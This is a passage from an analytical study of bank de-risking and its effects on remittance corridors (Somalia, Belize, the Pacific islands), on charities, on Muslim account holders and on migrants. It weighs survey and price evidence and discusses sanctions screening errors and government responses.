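The emergency pilot for the UK–Somalia remittance corridor never ran. The UK Government's *UK–Somalia Safer Corridor Initiative* (2015) explains that the market had proved resilient, so officials turned the pilot into a longer programme to make banks more confident. They had also worried that stepping in could itself unsettle the market.

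The programme divided the corridor into three stages. In Britain, HMRC more than doubled its inspections of money service businesses, to 1,400 in 2014, and an industry body issued guidance that gave banks a legal defence if they followed it. In Somalia, the World Bank and DFID planned to help write AML laws and set up an agent to supervise operators.

Banks found the middle stage, in Dubai, the hardest to understand. Somalia had no correspondent banks, so operators settled their debts through firms in Dubai, often their own affiliates. Suppose a trader in Mogadishu has cash from selling rice and needs dollars in Dubai to buy more. The operator's Dubai affiliate pays the rice supplier, and the trader hands the same amount in cash to the operator's office in Mogadishu, which uses it to pay families. The operator doesn't have to move any money from Dubai to Somalia. But the British bank sees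 only a transfer to Dubai, and its monitoring software can't distinguish a remittance from payment for a fictitious shipment.

The programme did not require any bank to reopen an account, because the government does not intervene in banks' choice of customers.

In October 2015, the UK government said it had no evidence that the flow of remittances from Britain had been interrupted. A collapse would have been hard to miss, since 3.4 million Somalis, 40 percent of the population, relied on remittances for basic needs, according to an earlier government document. The statement is therefore good evidence against a collapse, but much weaker evidence against a moderate fall, because nobody knew the size of the flow. The government used an estimate of $500 million a year, while Oxfam's figure was "more than" £100 million, then about $160 million. With estimates that far apart, remittances could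 have fallen by a fifth without anyone being able to show it.

The Center for Global Development looked for other signs of damage in the British register of payment firms. The number of firms and agents followed much the same trend before and after Barclays left. The chance that two randomly chosen agents worked for different companies, a measure of competition, fell very slightly. Operators that lost their accounts may have survived by becoming agents of larger ones or by finding costlier ways to settle transfers, neither of which would reduce the number of agents.

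Some of the damage lasted into the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Anti-Tribalism Movement, a British campaign group, reported that many Somali operators that could pay out across the whole country had been unable to open British bank accounts since 2013, and so couldn't accept payments online. A government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for International Development* put remittances at more than a quarter of Somalia's output in 2019, and at about a third of income in the households that received them.

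### The Caribbean and Belize

In the Caribbean, the main problem was that foreign correspondent banks dropped local banks. Belize, a country of about 400,000 people, is the best-known case. International Monetary Fund staff reported in 2016 that only two of its nine domestic and international banks still had correspondents that provided full services, and those two held about a quarter of the banking system's assets. A wire transfer from a worker in the United States to a customer of one of the other seven might have needed another route.

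Belize may have lost correspondent banks for several reasons. It is small, so its banks send correspondents little business. It was also an offshore financial centre, and Rice and von Peter's comparison found that such centres lost more correspondents than other places. If correspondents left because of the offshore business, they were reacting to a laundering risk, but their departure would also have affected ordinary depositors who had nothing to do with that business.

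Changes in payments were similarly mixed elsewhere in the region, according to figures from Nance and colleagues for three Caribbean offshore centres between 2011 and 2019.

| Jurisdiction | Correspondents | Number of payment messages | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | −35% | +40% | −33% |
| Barbados | −33% | +25% | −30% |
| Cayman Islands | −25% | +42% | −19% |

The number of payments rose while their total value fell, so the average payment became much smaller. Large offshore transactions may have moved elsewhere while ordinary payments continued. Some of the added messages may also come from payments passing through more banks. Remittances are too small a part of these flows for the table to show whether families received more or less money.

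Price data give only weak evidence of how the bank withdrawals affected remittances. The average cost of sending $200 to Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 5.9 percent in 2018 to 6.2 percent in 2019 while the world average fell, though it was still below the world average. The region includes Mexico and Brazil, so its average is a poor guide to costs on small islands. FXC Intelligence, which supplies data for the World Bank's price survey, ranked Haiti among the ten most expensive of 35 large remittance markets in 2025, up from 21st a year earlier. But this sharp rise came a decade after the main wave of withdrawals, and by then Haiti had become so violent that many businesses could barely operate.

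### The Pacific islands

Most Pacific island countries receive more remittances from Australia than from anywhere else, so Australian banks' decisions matter greatly to them. In the spring of 2015, Westpac closed all the accounts it held for remittance firms. Reports suggested that the other three of Australia's four largest banks had also left the sector or closed many accounts. In a survey two years earlier, more than 70 percent of 26 Australian remittance firms said they had lost an account or been threatened with an account closure. Firms with banking problems may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

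KlickEx, a digital money transfer firm in the Pacific, lost all 37 of its accounts within about 18 months. Euromoney's *Africa* reports that banks had come to see it as a laundering risk, although it had no known history of trouble with launderers. About 20 of the accounts were with HSBC and were meant for an expansion into Africa. Unable to make wire transfers, the company began flying or shipping millions of dollars in cash every day, which was slower, more expensive and more dangerous.

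Banks also sell money transfers, so when a bank closes a transfer operator's account, it can weaken a competitor. The Center for Global Development cites a World Bank finding that Australia's largest bank raised its transfer fees after a wave of closures. This is one of the few recorded price rises that directly followed de-risking. Some banks may therefore have gained from the closures, which neither fear of penalties nor low profit on the accounts would explain. But one bank's price rise is weak evidence of this, since the bank may have had other reasons to charge more.

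Over a longer period, sending money to the Pacific has become much cheaper. Scoop's *Remittances in Forum Island Countries*, from 2010, gives an average cost of 21.7 percent. The Central Bank of Samoa's *Visitor Earnings & Remittances Report June 2026* gives 7.36 percent for sending 200 New Zealand or Australian dollars to Samoa. The first figure covers the whole region and the second covers only Samoa, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference alone.

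Remittances to Samoa reached 953 million tala in the year to June 2026, up 5.5 percent from a year earlier. The country earned 702 million tala from tourism over the same period. Non-bank firms, mostly money transfer operators, handled 72 percent of remittances in June 2026, so operators still dominate the corridor even though many of them lost their banks. Local banks' access to correspondent banks remains precarious enough that foreign governments are spending public money on it.

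### The dispute over prices and volumes

Nance and colleagues argue that if de-risking had seriously harmed remittances, the harm should appear in global figures. The average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5 percent in 2009 to 7.2 percent at the end of 2017, while the number of correspondent banks also fell. Between 2016 and 2020, remittances grew faster than in almost any other period since 1990. They see no reason to assume that growth would otherwise have been faster.

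The trend has since continued. The World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide* gives a global average cost of 6.36 percent in its September 2025 report, and its *Cutting the cost of sending money home* puts the total sent in 2024 at $856 billion. The average cost does sometimes rise, as it did in the second quarter of 2024, from 6.35 to 6.65 percent, according to the World Bank. Still, these totals give little reason to conclude that de-risking has crippled remittances worldwide.

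However, totals this large can't show what happened in a small corridor. If all the money that Oxfam counted going to Somalia had stopped, the 2024 world total would have been only about 0.15 percent lower. Average prices can also fail to show what happened in a few corridors. Suppose the price fell from 9 to 7 percent in 357 of the 367 corridors the World Bank follows and doubled to 18 percent in the other ten. The average, counting every corridor equally, would still fall to 7.3 percent. Growth in recorded volumes can also mislead, because some of it comes from countries measuring remittances better.

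The best current prices for the corridors in this section come from a mixture of sources.

| Route | Earlier price | Latest price |
|---|---|---|
| World average | Over 9% (2009) | 6.36% (September 2025) |
| Britain to Somalia, Western Union, £120 | No comparable figure | 3.89% |
| United States to Somalia, Kaah Express, $200 | 6% (2024) | 6% |
| New Zealand to Samoa, NZ$200 | 7.87% (June 2024) | 7.34% (June 2026) |
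| Australia to Samoa, A$200 | 7.51% (June 2024) | 7.38% (June 2026) |

The two latest Somali prices are each one company's quote, from undated World Bank records. The Samoan prices, from the comparison website Send Money Pacific, vary so much from month to month that the small declines since 2024 may not be a trend.

None of these prices is alarming, and the Somali ones are below the world average. But the World Bank only began collecting prices for the corridor from the United States to Somalia in the second quarter of 2015, after Merchants Bank had closed its accounts, so the survey can't show whether the closures raised prices.

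The cost of de-risking to senders is the difference between what they pay and what they would have paid if the banks had stayed. According to the World Bank, digital transfers used to cost more than cash ones but now average around 4 percent, against about 7 percent for cash. An operator without a bank account can't take online payments, so it can't offer the cheaper service. If a Somali family in London has to use such an operator because only its agents reach their relatives' town, they might pay $14 instead of $8 on every $200. De-risking would then cost them $72 a year on monthly transfers, even though their fees had never risen.

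Prices in the United States are consistent with this but don't prove it. In the World Bank's survey for the third quarter of 2024, as reproduced on the website Money Transfer by Country, Dahabshiil, Kaah Express and two other Somali operators each charged 6 percent on both $200 and $500. Western Union charged 5.25 percent on $200 and 2.1 percent on $500. Operating without secure bank accounts could explain the higher prices, but the Somali operators may simply charge a customary rate or reach places that Western Union does not.

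The Center for Global Development came closer to a proper comparison by separating countries with a high laundering risk from the rest. Prices fell in both groups, but for four years they stayed more than a percentage point higher in the high-risk countries. The working group warned against blaming AML rules for the gap, since high-risk countries are often expensive to serve for other reasons. The gap was also there throughout, and it would have been stronger evidence if it had widened after banks withdrew.

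A better test of whether losing accounts raised prices could compare operators just below Barclays' £10 million asset threshold, which lost their accounts, with those just above it, which kept them. The two groups were probably similar in most other ways, so if the operators below the threshold raised prices faster after 2013, the lost accounts would be the likely reason. But with only about 140 firms, most of them presumably far below the threshold, there may be too few near it to compare.

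People send less money when transfers cost more. In two randomised experiments, Latin American migrants who received discounts on transfers sent more money in total. So if de-risking kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been, families probably also received less money.

### Couriers, informal brokers and stablecoins

When an operator loses its account, it can move cash by courier, pay through a bulk currency dealer, or use a smaller bank. British industry groups told Parliament that some firms also hid the nature of their business from their banks. This concealment undermines transaction monitoring. If a bank believes its customer is a travel agency, its software will compare the customer's payments with those of other travel agencies, and its investigators will ask the wrong questions.

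Customers can also switch to informal brokers, often called hawala dealers. A broker in London takes a customer's cash and asks a partner in Somalia to pay the customer's family, and the two brokers settle their debt later through trade, cash or transfers in the other direction. Licensed Somali operators settle in much the same way, but they have to identify customers and keep records for the authorities.

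The evidence that de-risking increased informal transfers is suggestive but not conclusive. In a Commonwealth survey described by Euromoney, officials from every continent where the organisation has members said that new AML rules had increased informal flows. They were giving their impressions, and informal transfers are hard to count. In a 2008 survey of Somalis in Britain, well before Barclays withdrew, 21 percent already used informal methods, so if a similar share use them today, closed accounts can't be the only reason.

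Samoa has unusually good figures for hand-carried cash. Its central bank counted 72 million tala in the year to June 2026, or 7.5 percent of all remittances. The share was 7.0 percent a year earlier and 7.7 percent the year before that, so people are not currently moving towards cash. Visiting relatives may bring much of it. Between November and December 2025, hand-carried cash rose from 5.3 million to 8.5 million tala as the number of people visiting family tripled, although the amount was just as high in May 2026 without a similar rise in visits. The figures don't go back far enough to show what happened when Australian banks closed operators' accounts.

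Cash almost certainly makes laundering harder to detect. GAO warned that transfers outside banks are harder to monitor and recommended that the Treasury assess the risk. A licensed operator that uses couriers still has a list of who sent money to whom, but investigators can no longer check it against a bank statement. If an operator claims to have sent $1 million for 5,000 families and its bank statement shows transfers of $3 million, investigators can see that something is wrong. If the operator sends cash instead, people outside the firm may never know how much it sent.

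The newest alternative is the stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar. A worker could buy $200 of tokens and send them to a relative's phone without a correspondent bank, and the relative could exchange them for local money. Pizzolato (2026), in *How correspondent banking works, adapts to digital assets*, notes that digital assets are challenging some of the economics behind correspondent banking. But there seem to be no reliable figures for how many people in these three places have switched to stablecoins because of closed accounts. In Samoa, electronic operators together carried only 3.4 percent of recorded remittances in June 2026, but that figure would not include tokens sent directly between two phones.

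Investigators can trace stablecoins more easily than cash because most move on public ledgers, where anyone can follow a token from one address to the next. Identifying the people involved is harder than with cash because the ledger does not name who controls each address, so investigators usually need records from the businesses that exchange tokens for ordinary money. Those businesses also need bank accounts, and banks may drop them for the same reasons they dropped money transfer operators.

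### What the cases can prove about cause

A case history can establish the order of events and sometimes how a decision was made. Barclays carried out a review at about the time of the HSBC settlement, prompted by fines according to testimony, and used a rule based on size. Together, these facts are better evidence than a survey response, and they make it likely that fear of penalties contributed to the bank's decision. The evidence for this link is stronger still for Merchants Bank because of the regulator's order.

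It is much harder to tell from a case what would have happened without the rules. Barclays might have dropped its smallest operators anyway, perhaps a few years later, because it earned too little from them. Its records of what it earned from each operator and spent on checking each one aren't public, and a bank defending itself in court has a reason to emphasise crime risk.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence, because researchers and journalists study the corridors where customers complained and politicians feared a collapse, and rarely report on those where operators quietly found another bank. The Center for Global Development called Somalia an extreme case and something of an outlier. Three years after the Center's first report, *Policy Responses to De-risking* (Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2018) found that the situation had partly stabilised and that no country was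 then at risk of losing access to international payments, though many operators still had trouble with their banks.

Monitoring software played almost no visible part in these cases. Barclays applied an asset threshold that a clerk could have checked on paper, and Merchants closed every operator's account after a regulator's order. Neither bank is known to have cited a pattern of alerts about the customers it dropped. Software may have mattered earlier, by making such firms more expensive to serve, or in closures that never reached a court or a newspaper. In the best-documented cases, though, managers decided to leave a whole line of business. Better detection of suspicious payments would have saved the accounts only if it had changed the managers' view of the entire category.

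## Evidence from account holders and charities

When Barclays and Merchants Bank dropped money transfer operators, the operators knew that the banks were cutting off a whole category of customers. By contrast, a charity or shopkeeper who loses an account usually can't tell whether others have too, and the bank often gives no reason. Surveys of account holders can show which groups report more trouble, but they are much less useful for identifying causes, because account holders often don't know why the bank acted.

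### Charities that work abroad

Charities had trouble with banks long before the problem was called de-risking. After the attacks of September 2001, FATF adopted a recommendation that called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. Nance and colleagues write that FATF had no real evidence for this. In 2016 FATF replaced the wording with a call for measures in proportion to each organisation's risk. Two years later, compliance officials from a large international bank complained that American examiners were still asking banks for lists of the non-profits they served. Such requests give a bank reason to raise its estimate of q, the chance of a penalty, regardless of what the listed charities have done.

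In 2016 the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns for non-profits, oversaw the best survey of charities, a nationally representative one of American organisations. It published the results in 2017 in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*. Two-thirds of the organisations working abroad had problems with financial services. Only 15 percent had them regularly and 31 percent occasionally, so presumably about a fifth had them rarely. The most common problem was a delayed wire transfer.

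InterAction (2019), an alliance of American aid organisations, presented the same survey's results separately for faith-based and secular groups.

| Problem | Faith-based | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers delayed | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Fees increased | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Unusual requests for documents | 23.2% | 28.2% |
| Bank refused to open an account | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Accounts closed | 6.3% | 6.3% |

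The "two-thirds" figure therefore mostly reflects delays, fees and paperwork, not lost accounts. Faith-based groups fared no worse than secular ones, but this is weak evidence about Muslim charities, which are probably a small part of the faith-based group. If one in ten faith-based charities were Muslim and a fifth of those had lost an account, a closure rate of just 4.8 percent among the others would produce the overall 6.3 percent.

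Nance and colleagues think the survey fits badly with the idea that AML rules are to blame. Charities named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers. The Middle East and North Africa made up only 10 percent of the countries they mentioned, and South Asia, including Afghanistan and Pakistan, 8 percent. But the number of mentions depends partly on how many transfers go to each region. Suppose American charities send 1,000 transfers to Europe, of which 20 are late, and 100 to the Middle East, of which 10 are late. Europe would get twice as many mentions, although a transfer to the Middle East would be five times as likely to be late. Without the number of transfers to each region, the result is not evidence either way.

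The survey also found that peacebuilding groups, which often work in war zones, were the most likely to have accounts closed, as one would expect if banks feared terrorist financing. But small organisations had more trouble than large ones, which low profit could explain at least as well. Most respondents (69 percent) thought the problem had stayed the same, and 14 percent thought it was getting worse.

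British surveys differ widely on what share of charities have had banking problems. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found that 42 percent of 2,500 charities had experienced them, according to *Charity banking obstacles reach crisis point* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* (2025), by Muslim Charities Forum, cites another survey that found problems at more than 90 percent of charities within two years. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on who responds and what counts as a problem.

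Many of the British complaints have no obvious connection with money laundering. Charities told ICAEW about poor service, high charges, and long delays in changing who was authorised to use an account. Alison Taylor, chief executive of CAF Bank, which serves charities, blames the move to digital processes and misunderstandings about how charities work, as well as a perception that they carry a higher risk of financial crime (ICAEW's *Banks* (2024)). A village charity with seven volunteer trustees may be unable to complete an online form designed for companies, even if the bank does not suspect it of anything.

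### Muslim charities

The most quoted figures on Muslim charities come from a survey by the University of Aberdeen and the Muslim Charities Forum, a British umbrella group. Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* reports that 68 percent had difficulty opening accounts and 42 percent had lost their banking services completely.

The survey covered 19 charities, according to Buaras, in *UK Muslim charities face discriminatory debanking crisis, report warns of humanitarian fallout*, so the percentages represent 13 and eight charities. Even if the researchers had picked the 19 at random, the true share that had lost all services could plausibly be from about 23 to 64 percent. Charities that had lost an account may also have been more willing to take part. The Charity Commission's figure is also 42 percent, but only by coincidence. It covers any banking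 problem at a charity of any kind, while the eight Muslim charities had lost all banking services.

If the true share is even half as large, Muslim charities are much worse off than the American non-profits, of which about 6 percent had accounts closed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys differ in country, date and question. Asking the same questions of Muslim and other British charities of similar size, working in the same countries, would give a far more useful comparison.

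The survey is more convincing about what happens after a bank stops a payment. One charity that ran a hospital couldn't pay its doctors and nurses for two months. Another, in the Middle East, said that local suppliers came to its offices and demanded payment at gunpoint. The doctors, nurses and suppliers weren't customers of the bank, so their losses are external costs in the sense used earlier.

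Banks mostly gave the charities little or no reason, according to Muslim Charities Forum's *Strengthening Financial Inclusion Through Responsible Philanthropy* (2026). Banks that gave a reason usually said the charity fell outside their "risk appetite". A bank could use that phrase after carefully reviewing one charity's partners and payments, even though it sounds like a judgment about a category.

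*Humanitarianism & the Exclusion of Muslim Charities from the Financial Sector* (Emon, 2026), a Canadian study, draws on published research and consultations with charities and officials. It gives no closure rates, but Emon describes an effect that such rates would miss. Some charities have withdrawn from places that need aid because payments there might alarm a bank and put their accounts at risk. No closure is recorded because these charities keep their accounts, but people in the places they leave lose their help.

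Banks can point to real cases of abuse, such as the 2008 conviction of the Holy Land Foundation, once the largest Muslim charity in the United States, for supporting Hamas. But the Canadian government's own 2025 assessment, which Emon quotes, found that terrorist financing in Canada was largely low in volume and value. The exit formula shows why a bank might still refuse the charities. If a small charity brings in $500 a year more than it costs to serve, and a terrorist-financing case would cost the bank $100 million, the bank loses by keeping the charity once the chance of a case exceeds 1 in 200,000, and hardly any charity could prove that its risk was lower than that.

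### Muslims with personal and business accounts

The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), which studies Muslims in the United States, asked people in 2022 whether they had ever had difficulties with American banks, such as a refused application, a closed account or an investigation into a payment. Chouhoud (2023), in *Banking While Muslim*, reports that 27 percent of Muslims said yes, compared with 12 percent of the general public and 14 percent of Jews.

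The respondents who had experienced difficulties also said what reason the bank had given.

| Reason given | Muslims | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with other accounts | 34% | 35% |
| Credit score too low | 31% | 33% |
| International transactions restricted | 29% | 2% |
| Money to or from an unfamiliar person | 29% | 13% |
| A key word in the transaction raised a flag | 24% | 4% |

Muslims and the public gave the first two reasons, which have little to do with AML rules, about equally often, but they differed on the other three. Among everyone surveyed, about 6.5 percent of Muslims and about 0.5 percent of the public had heard that a key word was to blame. Chouhoud points out that Muslims may make more transactions, such as transfers abroad, that attract scrutiny regardless of who makes them. The survey didn't compare Muslims with other people who send money to the same countries.

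Some of the results are hard to explain by foreign names or foreign payments. Among Muslims, 42 percent of white respondents reported difficulties, compared with 24 percent of Black, 14 percent of Arab and 6 percent of Asian respondents. Of the Muslims born in the United States, 35 percent reported difficulties, compared with 12 percent of those born abroad. If banks were reacting to passports and remittances, the opposite would be more likely. Chouhoud suggests that American-born Muslims may use banks in ways that lead to more difficulties, or may be quicker to recognise unusual treatment.

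The answers about non-profits raise a more serious doubt. Of the Muslims who had experienced difficulties, 62 percent said they had them with a non-profit's account. That is about 17 percent of all the Muslims surveyed, and it is hard to believe that one Muslim adult in six manages a charity's bank account, let alone has had difficulties with one. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, in which case the other figures could also be too high. The gap between 27 and 12 percent is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the survey can't show how much. Chouhoud calls the analysis "far from dispositive" and asks for studies that don't depend on people's own reports.

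### Dutch surveys and rulings

The Netherlands has studied the question more thoroughly than most countries. In 2023 its national coordinator against discrimination and racism concluded that banks were structurally discriminating against Muslims as a result of the anti-money-laundering law. The finance ministry promised to look for discrimination in how banks tackle money laundering, and paid for two surveys.

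The newer survey, reported in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (Hollander and van Werkhooven, 2025), had 4,643 respondents. Just over half had been in contact with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, and 4.9 percent of these felt they had experienced discrimination. The share was 9 percent among people with a non-European migration background, down from 14 percent a year earlier, and 4 percent in both years among those with no migration background. The Ministerie van Financiën warned that two surveys are too few to show a trend. In a statistical analysis, migration background and young age were each linked to feeling discriminated against, while income, education and gender were not.

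Both surveys measure perceived discrimination, which may not match what the bank did. Much of the perceived discrimination also had nothing to do with AML checks. Of the 201 people in 2025 who felt or suspected that they had been discriminated against, 20 percent had been dealing with a mortgage and only 13 percent with questions about a payment. They named age and finances as the reason more often than migration background, and 17 percent named religion.

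People complained most about excessive checking, which the law may explain. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024) notes that banks must check customers and payments more closely when they are connected with countries that FATF or the European Commission has listed for weak controls. Many of these countries are in Africa and the Middle East, so a bank that follows the law will ask some migrants more questions than their neighbours. If this is the cause, the unequal treatment comes from the rules and would continue even if banks were less fearful.

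KPMG also interviewed experts and customers. One man said his Russian wife had to explain her relationship with a supermarket and prove that a payment there was for groceries. Mosques reported that payment firms often stopped donations during Ramadan, when giving peaks. Some mosques and charities that can't get an account keep their money in cash. Banks treat this as a sign of laundering, so a refusal by one bank can make the organisation look more suspicious to the next.

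Migrant churches had been advised several times to put native Dutch people on their boards. One religious or charitable organisation did so, on paper only, and was then able to open a bank account. Presumably only the names on the form had changed. This is a single second-hand report, and something else may have changed between the two applications, but it comes closer than any of the surveys to isolating the effect of a name or nationality.

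Dutch customers can also complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which has considered whether banks may refuse people because of their nationality. It judges what a bank did, so its rulings are better evidence of discrimination than a survey. But the rulings cover only customers who complain, so they can't show how common discrimination is. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the party that discriminated takes some corrective measure in about 80 percent of the cases the institute rules on.

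Dutch supervisors have concentrated on how banks manage the risk of discrimination. *Tegengaan van discriminatie*, a 2024 review by the central bank, DNB, examined banks' risk analyses, staff training, complaints and audits. A year later, DNB welcomed better training and new work instructions. In *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), a study by the markets regulator, AFM, every participating firm acknowledged that customers experienced discrimination. This is not necessarily an admission that the firms treated anyone unlawfully. Better procedures also do not prove that banks treat customers better. Showing that would require comparing refusals and account closures between groups of customers.

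### Refugees and recent migrants

A refugee can look risky to a bank for reasons that have nothing to do with crime. Her passport may have expired or been left behind, so she can't easily pass the identity check. She has no history with the bank, so its software can't compare her payments with earlier ones. And she may send money to a country on a high-risk list.

Suppose a customer opens an account in March, receives £2,400 in back-dated benefits in April, and sends £900 of it to her brother in Turkey the next day. On a new account, a lump sum that arrives and partly leaves within a day resembles money mule activity. The same transactions would barely stand out among a thousand earlier payments on a ten-year-old account. An investigator could resolve the suspicion by reading her benefit letter, but a bank that closes new accounts cheaply and in bulk may never ask for it.

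Figures for refugees alone are scarce. In Britain, basic bank accounts exist for people who can't get an ordinary one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms that offer these accounts, found that some firms declined as many as 35.7 percent of applications in a year. The FCA called refusals at this level a "particular area of concern", according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*. The figure doesn't show how many applicants were refugees or how many refusals were justified.

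In the American survey, foreign-born Muslims reported less trouble than American-born ones, while in the Dutch survey, people with a migration background felt more discrimination than others. These findings may not conflict, because the Dutch category can include people born in the Netherlands to foreign parents. Neither survey is likely to reach many recent arrivals who don't yet speak the language well, so surveys probably describe this group worst, even though its difficulties are the most obvious.

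### Businesses near the Mexican border

American firms near the Mexican border trade across it, often in cash, in a region where drug money also circulates. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed the region's banks for a 2018 report and estimated that about 80 percent (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts for AML reasons. It estimated that a similar share had limited or refused accounts for types of customers that draw closer AML oversight.

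The second figure is better evidence of de-risking, because a bank may close a single account after a careful investigation. Both figures are shares of banks, so a bank that closed one account counts the same as one that closed 1,000. The survey therefore shows that the practice was widespread but not how many businesses lost their banks.

GAO also found that bank branches in the region filed about two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports in 2016 as branches in other high-risk counties. Some of this must reflect laundering. But each report takes work and makes a closure more likely, so local crime affects even an honest used-car dealer in a border town by raising his bank's compliance costs.

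### What British regulators' closure figures show

For *UK Payment Accounts*, the FCA collected figures from 34 firms in 2023 on accounts they had closed, suspended or refused to open. The politician Nigel Farage had lost his accounts that June, and the main worry at the time was that banks were dropping people for their political views. The firms "overwhelmingly" gave financial crime or dormancy as their main reason. The FCA's 2024 update again found that these were by far the most common reasons.

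UK Finance, the banks' trade association, defended account closures and refusals by saying that financial crime was the main reason for them and that banks close accounts only "after extensive review" (Credit Connect's *FCA sets out initial findings on bank account access and closures*). The FCA's headline finding only partly supports the first claim, because it combines crime with dormancy, and closing an unused account is routine administration. The finding would be true whether 700 of every 1,000 closures were for dormancy and 200 for crime, or the reverse.

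"Financial crime" is also a broad label that banks apply themselves. It can mean that a customer used a forged payslip, that criminals had taken over the account, or that the software had flagged transfers nobody could explain. According to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*, the 2024 update found that firms' reasons included risks to their reputation and "non-specific" financial crime concerns. Such concerns could follow a thorough investigation or a glance at the customer's line of business.

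These headline figures do not test the claim of extensive review. To test it, the regulator would need to sample closures and check what evidence the bank held on the day it decided. The figures also do not compare closure rates by religion or country of birth, so they neither support nor refute the Muslim charities' complaint. Emon proposes that Canadian institutions report each year how many accounts they terminate and why, but these reports would have the same gap unless they also included what kind of customer lost the account.

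### A shared name and a suspicious payment

Some of the problems reported in these surveys come from sanctions screening rather than transaction monitoring. Sanctions screening checks the text of payments as well as names. One of the complaints that prompted the Dutch research was about customers whom firms had refused because they shared a surname with an Al-Qaida terrorist.

Suppose a sanctions list contains an Ahmed Hassan born in 1971, and a bank has 500 innocent customers with that name. If the bank's software compares only names, it will stop payments by all 500, while a customer with a rare English surname will probably never notice the screening. If each of the 500 makes one screened payment a month, and the bank doesn't record who has been cleared, it will have 6,000 false matches a year. If the software also requires a birth year within two years of 1971, only about 40 of the 500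 will match, assuming their ages are spread evenly over 60 years.

Variant spellings make this worse for some groups. Muhammad, Mohamed and Mohammed are versions of one Arabic name, so software that required an exact match would miss real targets. It has to accept near matches, and the more spellings a name has, the more innocent people it will flag.

Screening software sometimes matches the right customer to a false listing, an error that checking a date of birth would not fix. Middle East Eye reports that Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its account after somebody falsely listed it as a terrorist organisation. It also reports that banks blocked transfers to the World Uyghur Congress, which campaigns for a Muslim minority in China, because of a listing based on Chinese disinformation.

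| Error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | An innocent customer has a name like one on the list | Compare birth dates and addresses, and record past clearances |
| Wrong list | The entry about the customer is false | Correct the entry and tell every bank that used it |
| Harmless payment | Normal activity fits a monitoring rule or model | Ask the customer, and adjust the rule |

Raising a monitoring threshold would not help Ahmed Hassan, because the bank must first rule out that he is the man on the list, however small his payment. The key words in the ISPU survey also seem more likely to come from screening payment text than from monitoring behaviour. Screening commonly stops a payment before it leaves, while monitoring mostly happens afterwards, so sanctions rules may also have caused many of the charities' delayed transfers. The surveys had no question about this, and most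 respondents wouldn't have known the answer.

### How to test for unequal treatment directly

None of these surveys compares customers who differ only in religion or origin. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring and housing make this comparison with paired tests, sending employers or landlords near-identical applications under different names. Chouhoud recommends similar methods for banks.

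If banks refused 10 percent of applicants with English names and 15 percent of equally qualified applicants with Arabic names, a paired test of account opening would need about 700 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Because banks check identity documents, researchers would have to recruit real people with similar jobs, incomes and credit records. Sending enquiries by email and comparing the replies would be easier, but a friendly reply doesn't show that the bank would open an account.

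Sanctions screening is much simpler to test. A bank or its regulator could take 1,000 ordinary names from each of several countries, none belonging to a listed person, run them through the software and count the false matches. To test monitoring models, they could change only the customer's country, as Multerer and colleagues did with simulated payments.

Closures are the hardest decisions to test, since a tester can't build up ten years of account history. A supervisor could instead give experienced reviewers several hundred files on which a bank was about to decide, with the customer's name, religion and nationality hidden in a random half. If the reviewers closed 30 percent of the Muslim customers' accounts when they could see these details and 20 percent when they couldn't, and other customers' results stayed the same, the details would be the likely cause. Payments to a mosque or to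 relatives abroad would still reveal some customers' religion or background, so the test would tend to understate the effect. Supervisors have the power to see such files, but the Dutch finance ministry told parliament in 2024 that preventing discrimination by banks is not part of the central bank's explicit mandate.

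## What happened when governments tried to change banks' incentives

In the exit formula, a bank keeps a customer if the fee income R covers the checking cost K and the expected penalty q × L. A government can lower the penalty that banks expect, make the checks cheaper or add to what the account earns. It can also make dropping the customer expensive, which the original formula left out. If D is what a bank expects to pay in complaints, lawsuits or fines for closing an account, it keeps the customer when

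R + D ≥ K + q × L

The island bank in the earlier example fell $80,000 a year short, so only a measure that shifted these figures by at least that much would save its account. Governments have tried all four approaches since 2014 but have rarely checked the results. In 2026 American officials proposed lowering the expected penalty for banks in general while giving them new reasons to be wary of many migrants' accounts.

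### Guidance against de-risking

Guidance works, if at all, by persuading bankers that the risk of serving certain customers is lower than they think. In November 2014, FinCEN warned American banks against refusing money service businesses as a class. A few months later, Merchants Bank of California closed its last money transmitters' accounts after its own regulator had issued a cease-and-desist order, which, unlike FinCEN's warning, could cost the bank money.

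In August 2016, the US Treasury and the bank regulators tried to reassure bankers by saying that about 95 percent of the compliance failings officials found were corrected by the banks without any penalty or enforcement action. This probably reassured few people who ran correspondent accounts. The American bank in the example leaves if it puts the yearly chance of a $100 million penalty above 1 in 5,000, and the 95 percent figure is little help in estimating that chance because it covers failings of every size.

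The Financial Stability Board coordinated the international response. Its November 2015 plan, as Woodsome and colleagues describe it, was to study the problem, clarify what regulators expected, help affected countries improve their own supervision and give correspondents better tools for checking respondents. They thought the effort commendable, but the number of correspondents was still falling in mid-2017. It fell at a similar rate from 2019 to 2022, and faster than before in Latin America and Oceania. The number might have fallen faster without the guidance, but this can't be tested because every bank received it. Still, if the guidance had changed many bankers' minds, the decline should have slowed more than it did.

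Part of the trouble may have been that the message from regulators' headquarters did not reach their examiners. In 2018, Woodsome and colleagues were still asking regulators to train examiners to judge the risk of money transfer operators and charities. A bank has little reason to trust a statement from Washington if the examiner who inspects it treats every such customer as a problem.

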